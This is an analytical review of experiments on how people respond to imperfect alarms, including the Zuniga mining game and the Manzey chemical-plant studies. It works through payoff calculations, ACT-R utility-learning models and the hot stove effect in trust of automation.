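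The table also explains the alarm rates in the results. Under these assumptions, the 91/15 alarm sounds almost twice as often as the 67/3 alarm, so a group that responds to every alarm will make almost twice as many prompted checks.

The 91/15 alarm was the most useful of the four, although its chime was the least trustworthy. A false alarm wasted about 6 minerals, whereas a missed cart meant losing out on 94, after subtracting the minerals used for the check, so catching a few more carts was worth many false alarms. A participant who came to distrust and ignore this alarm because of its errors would have given up the best available aid.

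These conclusions do not depend much on the two assumptions. If a check took 5 seconds, the break-even probability would rise only to 15%. It would be lower for a participant who often let the pointer slip out of the box, because that participant would lose less than 3 minerals a second by checking. Zuniga and colleagues report that the alarm was correct more often than not in every group. For the 91/15 alarm, that requires carts to have been ready at least 14% of the time. At that minimum, the four alarms would be right 50% to 79% of the time. If carts were ready half the time, the alarms would be right 86% to 96% of the time. Carts would have to be ready only about once in 100 occasions for the 91/15 alarm's chance of being right to fall to the 6% break-even probability.

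A check would have to be far more expensive before the differences between the alarms mattered:

| Cost of a check | Time away from the drill | 91/15 | 85/10 | 75/5 | 67/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minerals | 2 seconds | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| 30 minerals | 10 seconds | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| 65 minerals | 22 seconds | ignore | answer | answer | answer |
| 75 minerals | 25 seconds | ignore | ignore | answer | answer |
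| 82 minerals | 27 seconds | ignore | ignore | ignore | answer |
| 90 minerals | 30 seconds | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore |

Which alarm a person has affects the best response only between about 60 and 85 minerals. Above that range, the best policy is to ignore all four alarms.

The calculation supports the view that the rewards and the small loss from checking were enough to produce the result, and it provides no evidence of an additional, private cost. If the participants were weighing payoffs at all, the 91/15 group's 99% response rate implies that a check bothered them less than losing about 60 minerals would have. That amount is an upper limit on any implicit cost in the game, and the true figure could be close to the 6 minerals of lost drilling.

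### Checking when the alarm is silent

Unprompted checks are harder to explain this way, because their number did not differ between groups even though the best policy did. On the same assumptions, the chance that a cart is ready while the alarm is silent is 2.6% for 91/15, 4.0% for 85/10, 6.2% for 75/5 and 7.8% for 67/3. The first two values are below the 6% line, so participants with those alarms should have waited for the chime, while those with the other two had a reason to look anyway.

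This could be a real failure to adjust, but there are other possible explanations. The stakes were low, since an unprompted check would lose 3.4 minerals on average with the 91/15 alarm and gain 1.8 with the 67/3 alarm. The base rate also matters much more here. Nobody should have checked without an alarm if carts were ready only 14% of the time, but everybody should have if they were ready half the time. The calculation also treats the game as a series of separate occasions, whereas the value of an unprompted check would depend on how long a ready cart waits.

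Participants may also have known little about how many carts their alarm missed. The game did not announce misses, so someone who stayed at the drill would not learn of them. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that if the game made misses more obvious, people might adjust by checking more often without an alarm at the less sensitive settings, while still responding to alarms at the same high rate.

The experiment could have detected only a large difference between groups. The number of unprompted checks varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 39, judging by the error term in the paper's statistical test. With 15 people in each group, two groups would have had to differ by roughly 28 checks for the difference to be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison.

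### Limits of the evidence

Zuniga and colleagues acknowledge that null results "cannot be interpreted strongly". Small groups are part of the problem, and the high response rate is another. When people answer 97% of alarms, a better alarm can raise the figure by almost nothing, so the measure could detect only a tendency to ignore the worse ones.

A few participants may also have behaved differently from the rest, which the averages would not show. In the 91/15 and 67/3 groups, response rates had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so nearly everyone answered almost every alarm. In the 85/10 and 75/5 groups it was 15 and 20 points. One participant who answered a quarter of the alarms, among 14 who answered all of them, would produce the figures for the 75/5 group. We can't tell from the averages whether such participants found checking tiresome, distrusted the alarm or misunderstood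 the game. Accuracy is an unlikely reason, since they turned up in the two middle groups.

All four alarms were about equally able to tell a ready cart from an unready one and differed only in how readily they sounded, so the design also did not compare a good detector with a poor one. Participants disregarded a substantial difference in the chime's predictive value, which ranged from about 60% to 85% if carts were ready one time in five. But in groups where the chime was more reliable, silence was less reliable, whereas a hospital that replaces a monitor with a better one usually hopes to improve both.

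The experimenters also did not ask participants how accurate they thought their alarm was. Participants had good opportunities to learn this, because every check showed them whether the chime had been right, but the same response rates could come from people who knew the alarm's record and judged it good enough, people who never kept track, or people who simply did as the chime suggested. The experimenters had told them that the chime meant the system had sensed a ready cart, and the minerals were only points in a game. Practice may also have helped form the habit. With carts ready one time in five, the practice alarm would have been right only 40% of the time, but this was still far above the break-even line, so participants who learned to answer every chime during training had no reason to stop.

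Zuniga and colleagues started from an earlier experiment in which false alarms had changed people's behaviour. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had a perfect alarm. Another had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one, so 56% of its alarms were true. When an alarm was true, students took an average of 0.41 seconds to report the failure with the perfect aid and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no aid. The students who had learned to expect false alarms were evidently double-checking, though they still reported 93% of the failures.

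The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Dixon and colleagues deliberately used a gauge that was difficult to read. Students had to work out its value and compare it with a permitted range that changed from trial to trial, whereas participants in the mining game only had to see whether a box was red or blue. Dixon and colleagues also timed the final report of a failure, which came after any double-checking. In the mining game, the reaction time ended with the click that opened the cart's window, before the participant had seen the cart. Participants would make that click whether they believed the chime or doubted it, so the reaction time could not be used to distinguish belief from doubt.

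Players in the mining game answered an alarm by checking it, so the 97% is a poor match for what other studies call compliance, where people often act on the alarm without looking further. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 dual-task studies separated blind compliance from cross-checking. Blind compliance rose with the positive predictive value, much as Schuler and Yang had found, but cross-checking fell by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that value, a figure based on only three of the studies. At that rate, checks in the mining game should have fallen by about 13 points between the 91/15 and 67/3 alarms, but they stayed at 99%. However, people in Schuler's studies could skip the check and act directly on a good alarm, whereas the miners had to open the cart's window before they could collect the 100 minerals.

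The experiment also had no condition in which a check was expensive, so it provides no evidence that people will ignore a reliable alarm because answering it costs too much. The calculation in the second table shows that a sensible player would ignore the alarm if a check cost 90 minerals, but the students might have kept checking.

### The missing follow-up

Zuniga and colleagues presented the experiment as the first in a series and wrote that they were already exploring a higher cost of switching to the cart. They believed that participants had largely ignored how the alarm behaved mainly because this cost was low.

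No published follow-up has turned up, so the claim that cost was the main driver has no known test in the mining game. Exaly's *J Gregory Trafton, Greg Trafton* (2024) lists 74 papers by the project's senior researcher and covers the conference proceedings where the 2014 paper appeared, but it includes no follow-up. A second list, *J. Gregory Trafton*, has 133 papers and runs to 2025. It has no matching title either, though it omits those proceedings. The follow-up experiment may have stayed unpublished, or one of the other two researchers may have reported it somewhere less visible.

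The test would not be difficult to build. If each visit to the cart lasted 25 seconds, a check would cost 75 minerals, and with carts ready one time in five, players should answer the 75/5 and 67/3 alarms and ignore the other two. Reducing the reward from 100 minerals to 8, with a 2-second check, would also set the break-even probability at 75%. To find out whether people ignore even a reliable alarm, the experimenters would need a visit of about 30 seconds and would need to ask participants how often they thought the alarm was right.

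Later researchers have used a similar game with a more balanced trade-off. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), participants did a tracking task while looking for threats in photographs from a swarm of drones at 100 sites, with help from an imperfect threat detector. They too could see only one display at a time. But the researchers set the scoring so that the points a participant could gain by concentrating on one task equalled the points they could lose on the other.

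## How learning from rewards can leave accuracy out

A player in the mining game could have learned to answer every chime just by noticing that answering usually brought a reward, without ever judging how often the chime was right. Someone who learns this way keeps a single figure for each action, called its utility, and adjusts it after every reward. The cue's accuracy, the size of the reward and the cost of getting it all affect this figure, but the learner keeps no separate record of them. Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learns this way and had it play their game.

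### Utility learning in ACT-R

They built the model in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of the mind implemented as software that can perform laboratory tasks. ACT-R separates memories of facts and events from skills, which it represents as rules, such as "if the chime sounds, open the cart's window". Only one rule can act at a time, so when several fit the situation, ACT-R usually selects the one with the highest utility.

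Learning takes four steps:

1. A rule wins the competition and acts.
2. A reward arrives some time later. Every rule that has acted since the previous reward receives the new one, minus the time that has passed since that rule acted.
3. The utility of each of these rules moves part of the way towards the reward it has just received.
4. The rules compete again with their new utilities.

The third step follows the formula

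U(n) = U(n − 1) + a[R(n) − U(n − 1)]

where U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth reward, R(n) is that reward after the deduction for time, and a is the learning rate. The bracket measures how far the reward differed from what the learner had come to expect. If the two are equal, nothing changes. Over many rewards the utility drifts to the average reward that the rule receives, according to *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014). *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives a default learning rate of 0.2, which closes a fifth of the gap each time.

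Before comparing utilities, ACT-R adds random noise to them. For two competing rules, the choice formula in Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, reduces to

probability of choosing rule 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂) / (√2 × s)))

where s sets the amount of noise. Rules with equal utilities each win half the time. A rule that leads by twice √2 × s wins 88% of the time, and one that leads by five times that amount wins 99%. Because of the noise, the learner occasionally tries the weaker rule, which is its only way to discover that the weaker rule has improved.

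ACT-R once represented accuracy separately. *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R* (Fu and Anderson, 2004) describes an older scheme that valued a rule at P × G − C, where P is the probability that the rule reaches its goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the rule's cost in time. The program estimated P by counting successes and failures. In the paper's example, a rule with one success and one failure, a goal worth 20 and an average cost of 0.25 seconds has a value of 9.75. One more success raises P from 0.50 to 0.67 and the value to 13.13. Because these quantities were kept separate, a learner could immediately recalculate the rule's value if the value of the goal changed.

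Fu and Anderson replaced the scheme because it could register only success or failure, not the size of a reward, and because studies of dopamine neurons suggested that the brain learns from the gap between expected and actual rewards. Their replacement treats delay differently from the four steps above, dividing a later reward by 1 + K × delay, where K is a constant. It also subtracts a cost for each action. Division alone can never turn a gain into a loss, however slow the check, but subtracting the time can. *From recurrent choice to skill learning* (Fu and Anderson, 2006) extended the approach to sequences of actions, and Zuniga and colleagues refer to that paper for details of how their model learns.

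### The mining game by hand

Suppose again that a cart is ready on one occasion in five and that a check takes 2 seconds, which costs 6 minerals of drilling. A true alarm then brings a reward of 94 and a false one a reward of −6. The competing rule is to stay at the drill, which brings 0. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting utility of 0, five alarms from the least dependable aid (91/15) might go as follows:

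| Alarm | Reward | Reward minus old utility | New utility of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 94 | 94.0 | 18.8 |
| true | 94 | 75.2 | 33.8 |
| false | −6 | −39.8 | 25.9 |
| true | 94 | 68.1 | 39.5 |
| false | −6 | −45.5 | 30.4 |

After many alarms, the utility fluctuates around 54, the average reward for answering this aid. For the most dependable aid (67/3), it fluctuates around 79. About eleven false alarms in a row would push the utility from 54 to below zero.

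To turn utilities into choices, some amount of noise has to be assumed. If √2 × s is 10 minerals, a learner whose utilities have reached these averages behaves like this:

| Alarm | Utility if a check costs 6 | Share answered | Utility if a check costs 70 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91/15 | 54 | over 99% | −10 | 27% |
| 85/10 | 62 | over 99% | −2 | 45% |
| 75/5 | 73 | over 99% | 9 | 71% |
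| 67/3 | 79 | over 99% | 15 | 82% |

The best and worst alarms differ in utility by 25 minerals at either cost. With a cheap check, all four utilities are so far above zero that this difference has no visible effect on behaviour. With a check that takes about 23 seconds and costs 70 minerals, some utilities are above zero and others below, so the learner answers some alarms more often than others. Because of noise, the response rate changes gradually with utility, whereas the break-even rule prescribes a sudden switch. If the noise were three times as large, the learner would answer 86% of the 91/15 alarms and 93% of the 67/3 alarms even when checks were cheap. Utility learning therefore makes the learner indifferent between alarms only where the rewards are large compared with the noise.

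The better alarm earns a higher utility, but nobody could work out its accuracy from the utility alone, because a perfect alarm with a check that cost 46 minerals would also produce a utility of 54. This learner could not report how often the chime had been right.

The program that Zuniga and colleagues wrote was simpler than this sketch. It chose between waiting for the chime before checking and checking without waiting. They describe no rule for hearing the chime and staying at the drill, so the program seems to have responded to nearly every alarm because of its design rather than anything it learned. It was also rewarded only when it found a full cart. Under ACT-R's usual procedure, a wasted check would then carry no separate penalty and would only lengthen the wait for the next full cart, making that reward smaller. False alarms would affect what such a program learns even less than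 they do in the hand calculation.

### The model's fit

Zuniga and colleagues compared the number of checks the program made with the average for each of their four groups. For prompted checks, the program's figures accounted for 98% of the variation between the group averages (R² = 0.98), and its typical error was 3.5 checks. For unprompted checks, they accounted for 79% (R² = 0.79), and the typical error was 13.4 checks.

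Any program that answers every alarm would produce the first result, whether or not it learns. If carts are ready one time in five, the number of alarms alone predicts the students' prompted checks, as estimated from their response rates, with an R² of 0.99.

The R² of 0.79 for unprompted checks is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four averages to match, predictions unrelated to the data would reach an R² at least that high about one time in nine. The averages also differed by less than random variation between people would usually produce. Judging by the paper's statistical test, they typically lay about 5 checks from their common mean. Predicting that mean for every group would therefore have given a typical error of about 5 checks, compared with the program's 13.4.

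Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, object in general to this way of judging models. They looked at 15 recent journal papers that used ACT-R, and none evaluated a model by its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data. Likelihood can combine different measures, such as choices and response times, and researchers can calculate it for each person. They can also use it to compare rival models while penalising those with more adjustable settings. In the mining game, such an analysis could have shown whether utility learning described the few participants who often ignored the alarm as accurately as it described the many who never did.

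Zuniga and colleagues also took their program's close fit as a sign that memory might play no part in this task, since the program stored no record of past alarms. But a program that stored every alarm, along with the fact that at least half of them were true, would also have answered nearly all of them. They mention that it is also possible that people form explicit memories of their trust in an aid only afterwards, particularly if somebody asks, and the data cannot exclude this either.

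### Utility learners that respond to accuracy

Utility learning does not always lead to indifference. In *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, Tamborello and Byrne (2007) asked 109 students to find the one digit below five in a row of five digits and press its key, which usually took less than a second. On some trials one digit was red, and sometimes the red digit was the target. Partway through, without warning, the share of red digits that were targets rose from 16% to 84% or from 34% to 68%, or fell by the same amounts.

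Tamborello and Byrne measured how much longer students took when the red digit was wrong than when it was right. This gap should be larger the more a person relies on the red digit. The gap grew when the highlighting became more accurate and shrank when it became less accurate, and larger changes in accuracy changed the gap more.

Their ACT-R model had one rule for looking at the red digit and another for avoiding it, with a small penalty whenever the red digit turned out to be wrong. The model adjusted in the same direction as the students. When accuracy dropped sharply, the students' gap shrank by about 200 milliseconds, the utility-learning model's by about 100, and the older P × G − C scheme's by about 50. The older scheme changed slowly because it gave equal weight to all past trials. Each choice made a difference of only a few tenths of a second, which was probably too little for one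 rule to be chosen almost every time, so accuracy could still affect the choice.

The same comparison shows how misleading a correlation can be. Over the whole experiment, the older scheme correlated better with the students' results than utility learning did (0.75 against 0.64). But the experiment was meant to study the change in behaviour around the switch, and utility learning correlated far better with that change (0.86 against 0.25). Tamborello and Byrne were also surprised by how much their results depended on a single starting utility.

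Morita and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they modelled the use of automation. In the experiment they simulated, 63 people kept a vehicle on a winding line and could switch between steering it themselves and letting an automatic system steer. Each mode carried out between 30% and 70% of its commands. People used the automatic system more when it was more reliable, and less when manual steering was more reliable. An ACT-R model that learned from rewards reproduced the overall pattern, although Morita and colleagues had to extend the standard learning procedure, for instance by adding up rewards over time. Both modes did the same job, so the choice depended on which worked better. In the mining game, by contrast, a player compared a likely gain of 100 minerals with the loss of 6.

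Larger rewards can also make choices more extreme. Fu and Anderson tested their learning rule on a 1963 experiment by Myers and colleagues, in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would be correct. When one option was correct 70% of the time, people chose it on 75% of trials with no money at stake and on 87% when each guess could win or lose one cent. Without money, their choices came close to probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as it is correct. In Fu and Anderson's model, the shift occurs because the larger reward drives the two options' utilities further apart while the noise stays the same.

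To fit the data, however, they had to set the reward for ten cents only about 15% higher than for one cent. People evidently do not value rewards in proportion to the amount, so the utilities of 54 and 79 minerals are at best a rough guide to what the students in the mining game felt.

### Learners that track accuracy

A person could apply the same learning rule to the aid's record instead of to the rewards:

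r(n) = r(n − 1) + a[c(n) − r(n − 1)]

Here r is the estimated chance that an alarm is right, and c is 1 after a true alarm and 0 after a false one. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest alarm makes up 20% of the estimate and the one before it 16%, so the estimate depends heavily on recent alarms. A person who tracks accuracy this way still has to combine the estimate with the payoffs to decide what to do.

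While the payoffs stay fixed, the two learners are impossible to tell apart by their choices. In the mining game with a 6-mineral check, the utility of answering is 100 × r − 6, so if both figures start from matching values, they always rise and fall together. An experiment that records only responses to one aid under one set of payoffs therefore cannot show which figure people keep.

People may instead store individual experiences and consult them when deciding. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) modelled a search for targets in aerial images. Before each search, participants chose between an automated assistant, which pointed to a location at once but was right on only 70% of trials, and a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model stored each trial as a separate memory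 of the information on the screen, the choice, whether the assistant had been right and how long the search took. For each new choice, it recalled similar trials, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and selected the option with the shorter expected search.

Because the model stored accuracy separately from search time, it could also produce estimates of the assistant's reliability. These ranged from 77% to 81%, depending on the display, while people's ratings ranged from 74% to 82%. Both were slightly too high. The agreement is encouraging, but the ratings came from only 16 people, and the researchers had used data from the same participants to develop the model. Asking people for a rating may also prompt them to work out a figure they never used while searching.

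In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people a direct reason to learn how accurate an AI was. Each of 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw the AI's answer to a visual question and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and were then told whether it was. They earned a cent for each correct judgement. The AI was right half the time, so only its confidence could help them. For one group, the confidence was a fair guide to the AI's accuracy. For others it was too high or too low, and for another group it was reversed, so the AI was right more often when it reported low confidence.

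Over the 50 trials, correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With the AI whose confidence was reversed, they rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% of the other groups. Li and Steyvers described this learning with an error-driven rule. After each trial, their model compared the AI's success with what the person had expected, then adjusted the person's general trust in the AI and the weight they gave to its confidence. The model matched 75% of individual judgements.

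This is good evidence that people can learn to correct a misleading report of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they do so while answering alarms, because here judging accuracy was the task and the only way to earn the bonus. Utility learning could also explain part of the result if people learned separately how well "right" and "wrong" paid at each level of confidence. But with eleven possible levels and 50 trials, they would have averaged fewer than five trials per level, which makes a general adjustment more plausible.

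Under each of the rival accounts, a person with good feedback should respond to nearly every alarm in the mining game. The accounts differ only in what the person would know afterwards.

### When people see only the alarms they answer

All these learners need feedback, but people who ignore an alarm often get none. After a few disruptive false alarms, a person may therefore stop responding and miss the later correct alarms that would have changed their mind.

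Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which was burnt once and then avoided even cold stoves. They offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organisations avoid risk or change because of their character. Denrell explains how the effect arises in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates it stays away and doesn't. The bias also appears if people choose the option less often instead of avoiding it entirely.

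In the mining game, the effect would depend on the cost of a check. When a check costs 70 minerals, answering the most dependable alarm brings 30 minerals if the alarm is true and −70 if it is false, for an average of 15. Two false alarms in a row lower the utility from 15 to about −16, and the learner then answers only about one alarm in six. In the long run, it would answer about 77% of these alarms if it could see the outcome of every alarm, but about 63% if it saw only the outcomes of the alarms it answered. For the least dependable alarm, the long-run share is 9%, well below the 27% in the earlier table. When a check costs 6 minerals, the same learner still answers about 98% of alarms from the least dependable aid, because a false alarm costs too little to discourage it.

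Recovery can take a long time. Suppose a bad aid has driven the utility of answering down to −40, and the manufacturer then replaces it with a perfect one. At first, the learner answers only one alarm in 56. Four successful checks would bring the utility above zero, but the learner would need about 78 alarms on average to make them, compared with four for someone who saw the outcome of every alarm.

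Learners that store individual memories can also be slow to correct a low estimate because they avoid the option it applies to. In *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin gave 20 people 400 choices between a sure 11 points and an even chance of 21 points or 1, which also averages 11. By about the fiftieth choice, people were taking the sure option over 60% of the time, but the rate then gradually fell back towards half. The researchers' memory-based model showed the same pattern. After a run of bad luck lowered its estimate of the gamble, it chose the gamble less often, so the estimate took longer to recover than it had taken to fall. The effects of selective feedback are therefore not evidence for utility learning over rival models.

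De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analysed a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person learns whether the machine was right only after deciding to act, and always makes the choice that looks best for the present case instead of experimenting. Under some conditions, this person never determines whether the machine is better, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it. The person can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. De Véricourt and Gurkan offer their result as a reason why professionals may overrule good advice, but they proved it for an idealised decision maker and did not observe professionals.

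People may ignore a reliable aid because selective feedback leads them to underestimate it, or because they find it too burdensome to follow, even if they know exactly how good it is. Showing them the outcomes of the alarms they ignored would separate the two cases. Those who underestimated the aid should change course on seeing its full record, while those who found it too burdensome would not.

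### Changing the payoffs after learning

An experiment could separate utility learners from people who track accuracy by changing the payoffs after training and giving no further feedback. People who know how accurate the alarm is can work out the best response under the new payoffs. Utility learners know only how rewarding it was to rely on the alarm under the old payoffs.

Raising the cost of a check, as Zuniga and colleagues planned, would not reliably show whether players had learned each alarm's accuracy. If players were told that a check now cost 70 minerals instead of 6, a utility learner could subtract the extra 64 from a utility of 54 or 79. The results, −10 and 15, would lead to the right decision about each alarm without knowledge of its accuracy. If players also received feedback, both kinds of learner would eventually behave the same way.

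A better design would train two groups to have the same utility with different alarms. One group could use the 91/15 alarm and earn 100 minerals for each ready cart, while the other used the 67/3 alarm and earned 71. Answering an alarm would then bring both groups about 54 minerals on average. After both had heard the same number of alarms, the experimenters would announce a fine of 200 minerals for every check that found an unready cart:

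| | 91/15 group | 67/3 group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are right | 60% | 85% |
| Reward for a ready cart | 100 | 71 |
| Average gain from answering during training | 54 | 54 |
| Average gain from answering after the fine | −25 | 24 |

If players know roughly how often their alarm is right, the two groups should differ starting with the first chime, with the 91/15 group stopping and the 67/3 group carrying on. Utility learners in both groups should respond alike, whether by carrying on or by becoming more cautious, because they have the same learned utility and hear the same announcement. An error-driven estimate and a store of past alarms both predict that the groups will differ, so this test would not distinguish between those two explanations.

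The experimenters would have to hide the outcome of every check until the end. Otherwise, a single false alarm under the new rules would cut the 91/15 group's utility from 54 to 2, and a second would take it to about −40, after which utility learners would also stop answering. The experimenters should also wait until the end to ask how often the alarm was right, because asking earlier might lead people to start keeping track. If the groups behaved alike but gave clearly different estimates, people would have known the accuracy but not used it. If their estimates were alike too, they had probably never learned it.

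A variant could test people who ignore alarms. During training, each check would cost 90 minerals, so that none of the four alarms was worth answering, but the screen would show after each chime whether the cart had been ready. The experimenters would then lower the cost to 70. Players who had learned from what the screen showed should start answering the 67/3 alarm and continue to ignore the 91/15 alarm. Players who learn only from their own rewards would have little experience of answering either alarm, so they should treat the two alike.

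## Alarm experiments with points at stake

In four experiments with 256 participants, Manzey and colleagues showed people how accurate their alarm was before they began earning points with it. This rules out one explanation that the mining game left open, that players never learned how accurate their chime was. The alarms were right about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and each participant used only one.

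### The chemical plant and its payoffs

Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers of finished product arrived one at a time, and a control system showed a green light if the product seemed sound or a red light (the alarm) if it seemed faulty. Participants could let the container pass or, within five seconds, send it for rework with a few mouse clicks. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the answer.

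The machine had the same hit rate (80%), false alarm rate (40%) and d′ (1.09) in all five groups. Manzey and colleagues changed only the percentage of containers that were faulty, from 5% in the first group to 81% in the last. This raised the alarm's positive predictive value from 10% to 90% and lowered the negative predictive value, the chance that a green light was right, from 98% to 41%.

Before the main task, each person judged 100 containers without having to order anything and heard a buzzer after every mistake. They then estimated the alarm's record and saw the true figures. In experiment 1, 56 students then completed two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer. Each block lasted about 800 seconds. Participants earned 2 points for a correct decision about a container, lost 2 for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order. The points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top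 of a base payment of €7.

Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, and T the points a person loses on the ordering task by responding. Answering an alarm then earns 4p − 2 − T on average and ignoring it earns 2 − 4p, so answering pays when

p > 0.5 + T/8

T was probably small. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, people placed about 75 correct orders per block, earning about 0.14 points a second. If a response took two seconds, T was about 0.3 and the break-even probability was about 0.54. The break-even probability would exceed 0.7 only if T were more than 1.6 points, or 11 seconds of ordering. To earn the most points, people should therefore have answered every alarm in the 70% and 90% groups and ignored every alarm in the 10% and 30% groups. Ignoring alarms was also better in the 50% group, but only by 0.3 points per alarm.

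### Individual strategies behind the averages

By the second block, people in the 10% group answered about 16% of their alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. The average response rate rose almost in step with the alarm's accuracy up to 50%, as if people were probability matching, then jumped between 50% and 70%.

The averages hide what individuals did. Manzey and colleagues counted people as extreme responders if they answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms, and 35 of the 56 did one or the other. The table combines the two highest groups. Its counts for the other three follow from the group sizes and the paper's statistical tests:

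| Alarms that were right | Average gain from answering one alarm | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | −1.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | +1.3 or +2.9 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

People with a mixed strategy answered an average of 20%, 47% and 66% of alarms in the first three groups. If extreme responders answered 2% or 98%, the averages for the whole groups come to 16%, 31% and 47%. These averages are close to perfect matching, although few people in these groups matched. Those with a mixed strategy answered more alarms than matching would predict in every group, including the 70% group, where they answered 84%. The difference was statistically reliable in every group except the 30% group, where the test involved only five people.

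In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. The result first appeared in Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), which also found that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed response rates.

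Matching loses points when true and false alarms look alike. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 70% of them decides correctly in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who answers them all decides correctly in 70%. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that some people still matched when they were choosing for money and had no pattern to exploit. After reading a description of always choosing the likelier option, many of the matchers agreed that it was better. Matchers also scored lower than others on a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, which suggests that matching is an intuitive response that some people never question.

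This may help explain why so many more people were extreme responders in the chemical plant experiment than in the 1995 one. Seeing the alarm's true record in a table could have prompted participants to adopt a fixed policy. The difference could also come from how the researchers classified people, since a cut-off of 90% is somewhat arbitrary. Schuler objects that anyone who follows every alarm at first and later ignores them all would count as having a mixed strategy. Manzey and colleagues reduced this problem by classifying people only on the second block, after their habits had had time to settle.

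Mixed strategies lost people more points in some groups than in others. In the 30% group, they lost people about 42 points per block compared with ignoring every alarm, a large loss relative to the roughly 112 points they earned from ordering. In the 50% group, where mixing was most common, the loss was only about 10 points. The one person in the 10% group who answered nearly every alarm lost about 145 points, more than the ordering task was worth.

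Of the 44 people outside the 50% group, where the choice hardly mattered, 28 followed the best policy. Most people with the 70% and 90% alarms behaved alike, and about half of those with the 10% and 30% alarms ignored nearly all of them. The big change in behavior came between 50% and 70%, as expected from the payoffs. The similarity between the top two groups is the form of indifference in which people lose little by following alarms. The bottom two groups do not provide evidence of the other form, because their alarms were mostly false.

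People could have produced the same pattern without weighing any payoffs. Because participants lost 2 points for either kind of error and responding took little time, the break-even probability was close to one half. A participant who answered any alarm that was right more often than wrong would therefore have made the same choices as one who weighed the payoffs. The same rule would explain the near-total response in the mining game. To tell whether people were following this rule or weighing payoffs, an experimenter would have to move the break-even probability well away from one half, for example by deducting 20 points for a miss or making each response take 20 seconds. Manzey and colleagues caution that real alarms usually demand much more work than a few clicks, so their results may overstate how readily people follow accurate ones.

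The jump between 50% and 70% suggests a way to get more alarms answered. *Do we really need more stages?* compared alarm systems in a similar two-task setting, including one whose conservative threshold made it sound only when the evidence was stronger. By design, that system missed more events than the others, but the people working with it missed the fewest.

### When silence is usually wrong

Predictions based on the payoffs were least accurate for how people treated green lights in the 90% group. Because 81% of containers were faulty, even a green light was wrong 59% of the time. Reworking a green-lit container therefore gained about 0.7 − T points on average, or 0.4 if a response took two seconds. The best policy was to rework every container, whatever the light showed.

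Only two of the ten participants came close to doing this in the second block, although others reworked some green-lit containers. Manzey and colleagues describe these two, the only participants who did what the payoffs favored, as having completely lost their reliance on the system.

The other eight did not lose much, because there were about 28 green lights per block and ignoring the best policy entirely lost a participant about 11 points. The true record may also not have made it obvious that a green light was more often wrong than right. Out of 100 containers, it would have listed about 16 misses and 11 correct rejections, and participants had to compare those two figures themselves.

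An implicit cost of responding could also explain this behavior. If responding felt as bad as losing between 0.7 and 1.6 points, people could sensibly leave green-lit containers alone and still answer every alarm when alarms were right 70% of the time. But 0.7 points corresponds to 5 seconds of ordering, and a response took only a few clicks, so lost time is unlikely to be the whole cost. People may have felt uneasy about contradicting the machine, or treated the green light as permission to get on with their other work, though the experiment measured neither.

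### Checking, effort and workload

In experiment 2, 80 new students could check a container before deciding. To check, they opened a menu, waited two seconds and saw an image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Checking took about 8 seconds in total, during which they could not place orders.

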